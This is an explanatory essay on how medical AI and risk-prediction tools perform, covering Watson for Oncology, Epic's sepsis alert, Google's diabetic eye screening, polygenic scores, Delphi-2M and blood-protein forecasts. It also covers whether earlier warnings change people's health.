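The simplest reason a test may do worse in a new place is that the illness is rarer there. The invented test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and when 200 of 1,000 people were ill, 67% of those it flagged were ill. If only 50 of 1,000 new customers are ill, it flags 40 of them and 95 of the 950 healthy people, so only 30% of flagged people are ill. If the new customers also have complaints that resemble the illness, and specificity drops to 80%, the test flags 190 healthy people and only 17% of flagged people are ill.

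| Group of 1,000 | Specificity | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Share of flagged people who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ill | 90% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 ill | 90% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 50 ill | 80% | 40 | 190 | 17% |

Only the drop from 30% to 17% reflects a weaker test. A flag multiplies the odds of illness by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which is 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8. If 200 in 1,000 people are ill, the odds are 1 to 4 before testing and 2 to 1 after a flag, or 67%. If 50 are ill, the odds are 1 to 19 before testing and 8 to 19 after a flag, or 30%. A company that knows the local base rate can correct for it and give customers the right figure. At 80% specificity, a flag multiplies the odds by only 4, and correcting for the base rate cannot restore the lost information. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a company could truthfully quote the same AUC for the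 first two groups even though its warnings were less than half as reliable in the second.

Specificity often falls because the new patients are sicker in other ways. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, Epic's alert did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in such patients. A hospital's patients can also change after it adopts a model. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that total sepsis alerts rose when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Nurses at Michigan said the alerts had reached levels that "felt untenable".

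Hospitals also record the same facts in different ways. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, prepared a test of a model for septic shock, the most severe complication of sepsis, on intensive care records from Boston and Amsterdam. The two sets of records had different table structures and variable names, so the team built a separate database for each, converted the units and discarded readings it could not convert. It filled gaps with the patient's last reading or, if there was none, the average for the group. It also scaled each hospital's readings by that hospital's own averages, even when the model came from the other hospital. That is sensible, but it requires plenty of the hospital's own past records, so the test is a little easier than installing the model and using it immediately.

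Sometimes the software lacks a fact that the doctors know. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) describes a Chinese patient who had both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended combined chemotherapy and radiation, which could have spread the tuberculosis and killed him quickly, so his doctors treated the infection first. In another case, Watson ruled out a drug combination because of one poor kidney reading. The doctors repeated the test a week later, got a better result and went ahead with the combination.

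Software that copies doctors also copies their local habits, and there is a hint of this even within the United States. McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, asked three breast cancer specialists in New Jersey to choose treatments for real cases. One of the three had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, whose doctors trained Watson. She chose Watson's recommended option 84% of the time, compared with 75% for her colleagues, though a gap of that size could be chance.

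Finally, an accurate model lacks the data it needs if a clinic cannot take a clear photograph or a laboratory is slow with a blood test. Epic's alert and Google's eye screening both had this problem.

### Watson for Oncology outside New York

In the concordance studies, researchers entered patients' details into Watson and checked whether its green or orange options included the treatment chosen by the hospital's own cancer team. Zhou and colleagues pooled nine such studies from China, South Korea and India, with 2,463 patients. The team's choice matched a green option in 52.74% of cases. In the eight studies where orange options could also be counted, with 1,807 patients, the choice matched a green or orange option in 81.52% of cases. That figure is probably a little too low, since the paper's counts by cancer stage add up to 1,522 matches, or 84.2%.

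The choice between counting green alone and counting both colours therefore matters more than most differences between countries. Counting both is fair, because several treatments are often acceptable. But doctors with no experience of the cancer, whom Watson was supposed to help most, would still have had to choose among them.

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 Watson studies, including some from Thailand and the United States, and gives a range of agreement from 23.2% to 95.83%. Both figures come from small groups, the lower from 95 South Korean women with breast cancer and the higher from 24 Chinese women with ovarian cancer. The review also lists a result below its stated range, 11.9%, or 5 of 42 Chinese patients with stomach cancer. The next table leaves out groups of fewer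 than 50 patients.

| Cancer | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 93% of 638 patients, India | 23.2% of 95, South Korea |
| Colorectal | 91% of 250, China | 65.8% of 656, South Korea |
| Lung | 92.4% of 405, South Korea | 65.8% of 149, China |
| Stomach | 87.7% of 65, South Korea | 54.5% of 235, China |

The studies counted agreement in different ways, so small differences in the table mean little. The large differences show no clear pattern by country. South Korea has the lowest agreement for breast and colorectal cancer and the highest for lung and stomach cancer. Results varied with the country, the hospital, the mix of patients and the version of the software.

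Agreement didn't vary consistently with cancer stage either. Zhou and colleagues found 91% agreement on colorectal cancer in stages I to III and 75% in stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant organs. For lung cancer, agreement was lower in the earlier stages (63%) than in stage IV (91%), though the difference could be chance. Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023), in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, looked at 31 studies, 23 of them on Watson, and found 72.7% agreement in stages I and II and 73.4% in stages III and IV. For breast cancer, they found more agreement in the later stages and Zhou and colleagues found less, but the two teams divided early from late stages differently.

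The researchers who ran these studies mostly blamed local differences in drugs, prices and guidelines, and some of their examples are convincing. Among 102 Chinese women with breast cancer that had spread, Watson and the doctors agreed in only 27.5% of cases. About 40% of the disagreements arose because Watson recommended CDK4/6 inhibitors, which slow the growth of some breast tumours but were not yet approved in China. In the Chinese lung cancer study, agreement was 65.8%, and the researchers estimated that it would have been 93.2% if Watson's options had included two drugs used in China.

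*Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) compares the treatment of 65 South Korean patients with advanced stomach cancer with Watson's recommendations. The treating team's choice matched one of Watson's green (recommended) options for 27 of them. Of the other 38, half had had surgery and received S-1 alone, a chemotherapy drug routinely used in South Korea but not in the United States. Watson recommended other chemotherapy for these patients, in most cases with radiation. Three more patients refused a drug that Watson recommended because the national insurance would not pay for it, and three wanted to join a clinical trial.

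More generous insurance could also lower agreement between Watson and doctors. In the largest South Korean study of colorectal cancer, agreement on patients whose cancer had spread was 64.2% before the national insurance began to cover biologic drugs, which target particular molecules on or around cancer cells. Doctors then switched to these drugs while Watson kept ranking older chemotherapy first, and agreement fell to 20.3%. The insurance change caused this distribution shift without any change in the patients, and IBM could have corrected it only by noticing the new policy and updating Watson's advice for South Korea.

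Local conditions explain less of the disagreement between Watson and doctors than they seem to. In the largest breast cancer study, Watson agreed with doctors on 56% of 1,977 Chinese patients. The doctors attributed only 11% of the disagreements to treatments unavailable in China and 8% to treatments missing from Watson. They attributed another 33% to Watson departing from the American national guidelines and 48% to differences in their own judgement. Watson's departures from the guidelines, which Andrew Norden had also reported to IBM's managers, would have been as common in the United States as in China.

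Wu and colleagues also cover simpler programs that turn written guidelines into a series of branching questions. A French one matched hospital teams exactly for 91.7% of 1,624 breast cancer patients. A Dutch one reached 88% to 95% across three cancers, counting partial matches. These programs had an easier task than Watson because researchers tested each one in the country where it was developed. Still, they usually agreed with local doctors more often than Watson did, despite being much simpler.

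### Why agreement does not show benefit

*Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) compared a hospital team's treatment choices with Watson's for 69 patients. The team's choice matched one of Watson's green options for 46.4% of patients, and a green or orange one for 87.0%. Both usually followed the American guidelines, the team in 97.1% of cases and Watson in about nine out of ten. Guidelines often list several acceptable treatments, so two good doctors can disagree about the first choice without either being wrong. Kim and colleagues also warn that agreement is not itself a clinical benefit, such as longer survival.

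Three studies in Wu and colleagues' review found that patients lived longer when their treatment matched Watson's advice. Among 235 Chinese patients with stomach cancer, average survival was 30.0 months for those whose treatment matched and 16.4 months for the rest. Watson's advice may not explain the difference, because nobody assigned the treatments at random, and doctors tend to depart from standard treatment when a patient is old, frail or has a second serious illness. Such patients die sooner whatever treatment they receive. The stomach cancer researchers adjusted for some differences between the groups but could not adjust for a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient was too weak for standard chemotherapy.

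Aikemu, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, found the same pattern in 250 patients in Shanghai and thought that older age and worse disease probably explained much of it. They reviewed the cases where they disagreed with Watson and sent suggestions to the software's suppliers, who adopted most of them. One suggestion was to stop recommending chemotherapy after surgery for patients over 80. Agreement then rose in most treatment groups, though in several it slipped again among the last 50 patients. Some of the suggestions were probably real improvements, but when a hospital has the software corrected to match its own decisions, higher agreement is no evidence that patients will do better.

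Researchers could also raise the agreement score by leaving patients out. Aikemu and colleagues excluded cases that Watson did not support. The Chinese lung cancer study dropped 33 of its 182 patients for the same reason. If those 33 had counted as disagreements, agreement would have been about 54% instead of 65.8%.

McNamara and colleagues asked the better question of whether Watson changed doctors' decisions. Ten non-specialists, who normally treated other cancers, picked an option Watson had marked green or orange for breast cancer patients 75.5% of the time on their own and 95.3% after seeing its advice. They changed their choice in 39% of cases, compared with 6.4% for the breast specialists. (Several of the researchers worked for IBM, and Norden was a co-author.) The researchers used written cases and scored the doctors by Watson's own colours, so the results show that non-specialists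 followed the software but not that they chose better treatments. In the study of 1,977 Chinese patients, doctors who saw Watson's options for real patients changed the treatment in only 5% of cases.

### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so even a few hours' warning could be valuable. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on.

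*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the study's alert level, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught the other 843, or 33%, while flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 18%. About 12% of its alerts were correct. The alerts also gave doctors little new information, because the model flagged only 183 sepsis cases, or 7%, in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics.

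Part of the Epic sepsis model's apparent loss of accuracy at new hospitals came from differences in measurement. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that "we differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis". Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could be counted as predicting sepsis that the doctor already suspected. It may never have been as accurate as Epic's figure suggested, even at the hospitals whose records Epic used. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that it did no better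 in two county emergency departments, where they judged that a random alert would have similar specificity.

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems that had each adjusted it before switching it on. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. Across the four systems, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. This time, Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were a fair estimate of the new version's accuracy.

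| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 35 |

Wong, Currey and colleagues set the alert level separately at each place so that the model would catch 60% of cases, which required a score of 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Using Emory's level at Michigan would have missed many more cases. The model separated ill from healthy patients better at MetroHealth than in Oregon, yet a smaller share of its alerts at MetroHealth was right, because sepsis was less than a third as common there. If the model's specificity at MetroHealth had been the same as in Oregon, only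 about 8% of its alerts there would have been right.

These figures also leave out patients for whom the model had too little data. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its scores in the first hour if a blood count has not come back, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%. The excluded share depends partly on how fast each hospital draws blood and runs the test, which no change to the model can fix.

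The 2026 results are consistent with local adjustment recovering lost accuracy, but they can't prove it, because Epic also changed the method and the inputs when it allowed adjustment. No site ran the new version unadjusted, so the study was not strictly an external validation. It shows that a hospital with good records and staff to adjust the model can expect reasonable accuracy, but it provides little evidence about a hospital that uses it without adjustment. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

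Studies can also report different accuracy for the same model because they count its scores differently. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version when each hospital stay counts once. When every separate score counts, the AUC for the same patients is 0.62, and there are about 24 false alerts for each true one. A buyer who compared one hospital's 0.86 with another's 0.62 could easily mistake a difference in counting for a failure to transfer.

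### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Google's system examines photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. On stored images it had matched specialists, with sensitivity and specificity of about 90% or more. Thai nurses were already taking such photographs and sending them to specialists, who could take weeks to reply, whereas the system could answer within minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, watched nurses use the system at 11 clinics. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Few of the clinics had a room that staff could darken properly, and many photographs came out dim or blurred. Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see nothing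 wrong. Uploading was slow, and when one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours, it screened 100 people that day instead of the usual 200.

The rejected photographs do not show that the system misread the eyes it graded. Refusing to judge a bad photograph is the safe choice, and a company could argue that the system worked as designed. But tests on stored images usually use photographs that somebody has already found good enough, so Google could not have learned from them that the system would reject a fifth of Thai patients' images.

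The follow-up study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), had much better results. It followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system had 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for Thai retina specialists who read the same images. The model had kept its accuracy in a new country, and the earlier problems had come from rooms, cameras and internet connections.

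Duke University's Sepsis Watch also performed well at a new site. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it at Summa Health, a community health system that had no part in building it. The test covered 205,005 visits to four emergency departments, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025). *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), a review of sepsis treatment, describes the model's performance there as strong, but adds that such results "remain uncommon across all models".

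### The forecasts that nobody has moved

Losing accuracy in new places is a real problem, but it doesn't affect every model, it need not be permanent, and it explains only part of Watson's trouble. Researchers could run the sepsis and eye-disease tests only because they could quickly find out whether the predictions were right. A long-range forecast takes years to check in one city, and years more in the next unless that city already has suitable records.

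iCarbonX has published no accuracy figure for its disease forecasts, so there is nothing to compare with a result from a second place. If it publishes one, all the mechanisms above will apply. Dongtai's residents share a region, a diet and a local health service, and the company measures their blood with its own devices. A team elsewhere would have to reproduce those measurements before it could test the model.

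## How much of a person's future illness can be predicted

A model could keep its accuracy everywhere it is used and still predict too weakly to be worth selling. There is a limit to what any software can forecast, because some causes of illness arise after the test and some illness is due to chance. Researchers have estimated this limit for predictions from the genome. Since 2024, large studies have also measured how well models predict illness from past diagnoses, blood proteins and several kinds of data combined.

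### Why a real risk factor can predict badly

Suppose that a marker triples the odds of a disease, and that 10% of the people who stay healthy carry it. An odds ratio is the same in both directions: if carriers have three times the odds of falling ill, people who fall ill have three times the odds of being carriers. Among the healthy, the odds of carrying the marker are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Among the ill they are 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, so only 25% of the people who fall ill carry the marker. In a group of 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom fall ill, the numbers look like this:

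| | Carry the marker | Do not carry it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall ill | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Stay healthy | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |

Carriers have a 22% risk of falling ill, compared with 8% for everyone else. That difference is worth publishing, but a company that warned every carrier would miss three-quarters of the people who fell ill, and most of its warnings would go to people who stayed well.

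The example comes from Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, who give the general formula:

odds ratio = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

By this formula, a marker with an odds ratio of 3 that catches 80% of cases also wrongly flags 57% of healthy people. The invented test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an odds ratio of 4 × 9, or 36. One form of oestrogen therapy is considered a strong risk factor for womb cancer, and its odds ratio is about 3. Genetic markers usually have much smaller ratios. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* calculates that a marker with a ratio of 1.5 would wrongly flag about 73% of healthy people to catch 80% of cases.

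Combining markers helps less than one might expect. Pepe and colleagues started with a blood marker for pancreatic cancer that caught 68% of cases while wrongly flagging 5% of people without the disease. Adding a second marker raised the share of cases caught only to 71%, even though the second marker was strongly associated with the cancer after accounting for the first.

### What identical twins reveal about the genome

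Identical twins have almost the same genome, so if only one twin develops a disease, a DNA test could not have predicted which one. Roberts, Vogelstein and colleagues (2012) used this in *The Predictive Capacity of Personal Genome Sequencing* to estimate how well a perfect genetic test could predict disease if it accounted for the effect of every variant and every combination of variants. Their records came from twin registries in four Nordic countries and the United States and covered 24 diseases and more than 53,000 pairs, according to the BMJ (2012).

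Among 8,437 pairs of identical female twins, both twins had breast cancer in 42 pairs and only one had it in 505. So of the 589 women with breast cancer, 84 (14%) had a twin who also had it, about four times the 3.5% rate among all the women in the registry. Genes may therefore matter a good deal, but 86% of the patients had an identical twin without the disease.

A few women at very high risk and many at moderately raised risk can produce the same twin counts. Roberts and colleagues therefore divided the population into 20 groups by genetic risk and searched for the distributions of risk that fitted the counts and made a test perform as well, or as badly, as possible. For most diseases, they defined a positive result as a total risk of at least 10%.

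Even in the best case, the test would miss most future patients in 13 of 27 disease categories (three diseases are counted separately for men and women). It could find more than 75% of them in only four: thyroid autoimmunity, type 1 diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and deaths from heart disease in men. A negative result would offer little reassurance, since in 22 categories the person's risk would still be at least half the average. But more than 90% of people could get a positive result for at least one disease. 23andMe's blog post *Great Expectations for Personal Genomes* (2012) put that finding first. It is good news for a company selling reports, but the test would still have to warn people about the diseases they will actually get.

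The ceiling is approximate. Twins also share a childhood, which makes genes look more predictive than they are. Some of the healthy twins may have fallen ill later, which has the opposite effect. The promising Alzheimer's figure rests on 398 pairs, and both twins had the disease in only two of them. The method also excludes rare diseases caused by a single gene, for which sequencing can be highly informative. However, the broad conclusion doesn't depend on one dataset. *How accurate can genetic predictions be?* (Dreyfuss, Levner and colleagues, 2012) derives mathematical limits on genetic tests from how heritable and how common a trait is.

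All this was public before the companies raised most of their money. Janssens and van Duijn (2010) wrote in *An epidemiological perspective on the future of direct-to-consumer personal genome testing* that the tests on sale were of limited use, mainly because they predicted poorly.

### What polygenic scores add

A polygenic score, the usual way to predict disease from a genome, adds up the small effects of hundreds to millions of common variants. *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* (Hingorani, 2025) reviewed scores for 28 common diseases. At a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, the typical score caught 11% of those who fell ill (equivalent to an AUC of 0.62). If 100 people in 1,000 are going to fall ill, such a score flags 11 of them and 45 of the other 900.

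Adding the score to the usual risk factors, as defenders say doctors would, improved prediction only slightly in Hingorani's reanalysis of a study on heart disease and stroke. The usual factors caught 60% of cases and wrongly flagged 24% of healthy people. With the score added, the figures were 61% and 23%. He estimates that doctors would have to genotype 5,882 people to prevent one extra heart attack or stroke, even if everyone who qualified took statins. He argues that age alone predicts about as well as the full set of risk factors.

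Polygenic scores predict some of a person's risk of heart disease. In *Interplay between family history and polygenic risk for coronary heart disease*, which covered more than 61,000 people, a high score and a family history each independently predicted higher risk. Heart disease developed in 3.5% of people with the lowest scores and no family history, and in 7.8% of those with the highest scores and a family history. The rate more than doubled, but 92% of the highest-risk group did not develop the disease during the study. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action*, a review, reports that scores identify 8% of people as having more than three times the usual risk of coronary disease, but that adding a score to a standard formula raised an AUC-like measure of accuracy only from 0.76 to 0.78. The scores also work best in people of European ancestry.

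The strongest argument for polygenic scores is that they can be measured in young people, decades before blood pressure or cholesterol rises. *Development and validation of a risk prediction algorithm for high-risk populations* recommends them for early assessment for this reason. Hingorani's breast cancer example counts against at least one such use. Researchers had estimated the effect of offering mammograms to the 20% of women in their forties with the highest scores. Lowering the screening age from 50 to 48 would find a similar number of cancers and prevent a similar number of deaths, without genotyping four million women.

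### Delphi-2M

The most impressive general forecaster of disease so far uses no genetic data. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model adapted from GPT-2, an early version of the technology behind chatbots. Delphi-2M learns which diagnosis is likely to come next in a person's life, much as a chatbot learns which word is likely to come next in a text. It uses the person's past diagnoses and their age at each, as well as their sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking.

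The model estimates a rate for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. If one illness has a rate of 2% a year and another 6%, the second is three times as likely to come first. The rates together also give the expected time until the next event. The model updates all the rates after each new diagnosis.

Shmatko and colleagues trained the Delphi-2M model on 402,799 UK Biobank participants and tested it on another 100,639. Its average AUC across diseases was 0.76. They calculated this among people of the same sex and similar age, so a model that used only age and sex would have scored close to 0.5. Predicted disease rates were also close to the observed rates. When the model used only records at least ten years old, the AUC fell to 0.70.

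They then ran the model, unchanged, on the records of 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80. The average AUC was 0.67, even though the Danish records had no information on weight, smoking or drinking. In the comparable British test, which also left a one-year gap before the forecast period, the average was 0.69. So Delphi-2M transferred well between two rich countries with good public records, unlike most of the products in the previous section.

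Delphi-2M predicted heart disease and dementia as well as the standard risk scores did, and it predicted death better. For diabetes it did worse than HbA1c, a single cheap blood test. Some of its predictions also reflected how the records were collected. It predicted a rate of septicaemia eight times higher for people with any hospital record than for others, partly because the dataset did not include hospital records for everyone. Its training data came from UK Biobank, whose volunteers are healthier and richer than average.

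A single model that can take the place of dozens of separate scores is a major achievement, and it comes closer to Hood's and Wang's vision than anything their companies published. But it only forecasts, so it can't serve as Wang's digital copy, on which a customer could try out different choices. Shmatko and colleagues caution against treating its patterns as causes that someone could change.

### Forecasting how many and forecasting who

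Shmatko and colleagues also used Delphi-2M to simulate the later lives of more than 63,000 people from their records up to age 60. The simulated population had almost the right rate of each disease at ages 70 to 75. For individuals, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year, and fewer than 14% after 20 years. In simulations that used only age and sex, 12% to 13% were correct.

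These results are compatible because errors about individuals cancel out in a large group. If 1,000 people each have a 10% risk, about 100 will fall ill, probably between 80 and 120, but nobody can say which ones. A model that gave each of them a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5.

Even if everyone's true risk were known, it could still be hard to predict who would fall ill. Suppose 500 people have a true risk of 5% and 500 have a true risk of 15%. Then 25 people in the first group fall ill and 75 in the second. A model that sorted everybody into the correct group would have an AUC of only 0.64, because 425 people in the high-risk group stay well. Only a further measurement that distinguished between people within the groups could improve on this. The AUC can be much higher for illnesses whose risks differ enormously between people, or for which a test detects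 the disease process itself.

Delphi-2M could already help a health service plan hospital beds, which depends on how many people will fall ill. Calibrated risks can also help individuals, since someone with a 10% risk of a heart attack can sensibly take a cheap, safe drug without knowing whether they would have had one. But some companies promised to predict which people would fall ill.

### Blood proteins

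Levels of proteins in the blood change as a person ages, smokes or begins to fall ill, whereas the inherited genome stays the same. *Proteomic signatures improve risk prediction for common and rare diseases* (Carrasco-Zanini, Pietzner and colleagues, 2024) measured about 3,000 blood proteins in 41,931 UK Biobank participants and used them to forecast 218 diseases over the following ten years. It compared these forecasts with those of a basic model that used age, sex, body mass index, ethnicity, smoking, drinking and family history.

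Adding between 5 and 20 proteins clearly improved the forecast for 67 of the 218 diseases. The typical gain for those 67 was 0.07 on the C-index, a measure similar to the AUC that is used in studies that follow people over time. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of healthy people, the basic model identified 25% of cases and the protein model 45.5%. For 52 diseases, proteins did better than 37 routine blood tests. The gains were concentrated in blood and immune diseases, and among the 67 they tended to be larger for the rarer ones. For seven diseases where a polygenic score helped, it typically added 0.03 to the C-index, compared with 0.08 for proteins.

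Some of the best results are for rare diseases, which limits their practical value. For multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, a test based on five proteins caught half of the cases while wrongly flagging 5% of people who did not develop the disease. If 50 people in 10,000 developed it within ten years, the test would flag 25 of them and about 500 others, so roughly 5% of the people flagged would develop the disease.

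Part of the gain probably comes from early detection. Carrasco-Zanini and colleagues excluded illnesses diagnosed in the first six months, but some diseases take years to diagnose, so certain proteins may be signs of an illness that had already begun. Detecting such an illness could be more valuable than forecasting one, but protein measurements should then be compared with existing diagnostic tests. That comparison wasn't possible for coeliac disease, where proteins identified 81% of cases at the same 10% cut-off, because UK Biobank lacked the antibody tests that doctors use.

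The team could check only six diseases in a separate English study, EPIC-Norfolk. The improvement held up for five, one of them only over 20 years, but the groups were small and some had very few cases.

### Do more layers of data help?

iCarbonX and Arivale bet on combining many kinds of measurement. Three recent studies tested such combinations against ordinary clinical information.

| Forecast | Clinical information alone | Best single layer added | Several layers added |
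|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, over 18 years | 0.725 | 0.735 (polygenic score) | No improvement on 0.735 |
| Type 2 diabetes, over 10 years | 0.862 | 0.884 (proteins) | 0.891 (proteins, metabolites, polygenic score) |
| Heart attacks and similar events in people with diabetes, over 10 years | 0.766 | 0.835 (proteins) | 0.846 (proteins, metabolites) |

The figures are AUCs for blood pressure and C-indices for the other two.

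*Value of Multiomics Over Clinical Risk Factors in Hypertension Prediction* (Vuori, Ruuskanen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the mix of data that Arivale sold. It used genomes, 226 blood measurements of metabolites and 258 species of gut bacteria from 2,573 Finns with normal blood pressure, 393 of whom later developed high blood pressure. Gut bacteria alone had an AUC of 0.529, barely better than guessing. Adding them to the clinical information lowered the AUC to 0.720, and adding metabolites lowered it to 0.709. Extra data can make predictions worse when there are hundreds of measurements and only a few hundred cases to learn from, because the software picks up chance patterns that do not recur in new people.

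Proteins were more useful. In a study of 42,840 people, *Large-scale multi-omics enhance risk prediction for type 2 diabetes*, Xie, Herder and Schöttker (2026) found that 15 proteins improved a formula that already included HbA1c. Adding metabolites and a polygenic score then ranked seven more pairs of people correctly in every thousand. Xie and colleagues suggest that doctors use proteins alone, because that is simpler. The gain was larger in *Improved sex-specific cardiovascular risk prediction with multi-omics data*, the source of the table's last row, but the polygenic score did not significantly improve on the proteins alone.

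Pessimists were largely right that genomes and gut bacteria are poor predictors of common illness in healthy people, but they underestimated blood proteins. On this evidence, SomaLogic, a protein company in which iCarbonX had invested, was the most promising of iCarbonX's partners for predicting illness. There is little evidence so far that each new layer of data adds much to the others.

One part of Arivale's premise, that repeated testing improves prediction, remains open. Vuori, Xie and Carrasco-Zanini and their colleagues all used a single round of samples per person, while Arivale tested members about every six months and looked for changes. A rising protein level might predict illness better than a high one. Its link with illness might also weaken over the years, as happened with the proteins linked to sudden death in *Identification of a plasma proteomic signature associated with sudden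 cardiac death risk*.

Measuring how much of a person's future illness can be predicted takes far more people than the ventures had. The protein study drew on roughly 42,000 people, yet its rarest diseases had only 81 cases among them, with extra patients added for some diseases. UK Biobank began recruiting in 2006, and its protein forecasts appeared in 2024. A company that had taken blood from 42,000 customers when Arivale launched would have had its ten-year results in 2025, six years after Arivale closed.

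## Whether earlier warnings made people healthier

Even a health forecaster as good as the best protein models would help its customers only if somebody acted on its warnings and acting early worked better than waiting for symptoms. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing who gets a warning and following everyone's health. They have done so with genetic risk reports, workplace wellness programmes and heart-risk check-ups, and in 2026 they published the first such trial of a blood test that uses machine learning to look for many cancers at once.

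### How an accurate warning can fail

Sometimes people can do nothing about an early warning. One version of a gene called APOE raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009), in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*, recruited 162 adults who had a parent with the disease and chose at random who would learn which version they had. Over the next year, those who learned it were no more anxious or depressed than the others. That was reassuring, but doctors had no drug to offer them that would prevent the disease.

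In other cases there is something to do, such as losing weight after a warning about diabetes, and people don't do it.

Follow-up tests can also do harm. A positive result from a cancer blood test leads to scans and sometimes a biopsy, which can injure people who turn out to be healthy. The extra work can delay diagnosis for patients who already have symptoms.

The hardest failure to spot is a test that only brings the diagnosis forward. Suppose a man's cancer would cause symptoms at 67 and kill him at 70. A screening test finds it at 63, but treatment at 63 works no better than treatment at 67, so he still dies at 70. His survival after diagnosis rises from three years to seven, which makes him a five-year survivor, but he lives no longer and spends four more years as a cancer patient. Researchers call those four years lead time. Screening can also find slow cancers that would never have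 caused symptoms, which is called overdiagnosis. Patients with these cancers do very well, so they make a test look effective even though it didn't help them.

For these reasons, researchers judge screening by comparing deaths among everyone offered the test with deaths among everyone not offered it. Comparing advanced cancers in the same way gives a faster but less certain answer.

### Telling people their risk

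*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) pooled 18 studies in which researchers told some participants their DNA-based risk of a disease. Six of the studies measured smoking, seven diet and six exercise. Telling people their risk had no significant effect on any of the three. Many of the studies were small and of low quality, so a modest effect remains possible.

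*Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk of Type 2 Diabetes* (Godino, van Sluijs and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of 569 healthy adults. Everyone got ordinary lifestyle advice, and some also got an estimate of their diabetes risk, based either on their genes or on facts such as age and weight. Because people may exaggerate how much they exercise, the researchers measured activity with a sensor that recorded heart rate and movement. Eight weeks after the advice, all the groups were about equally active.

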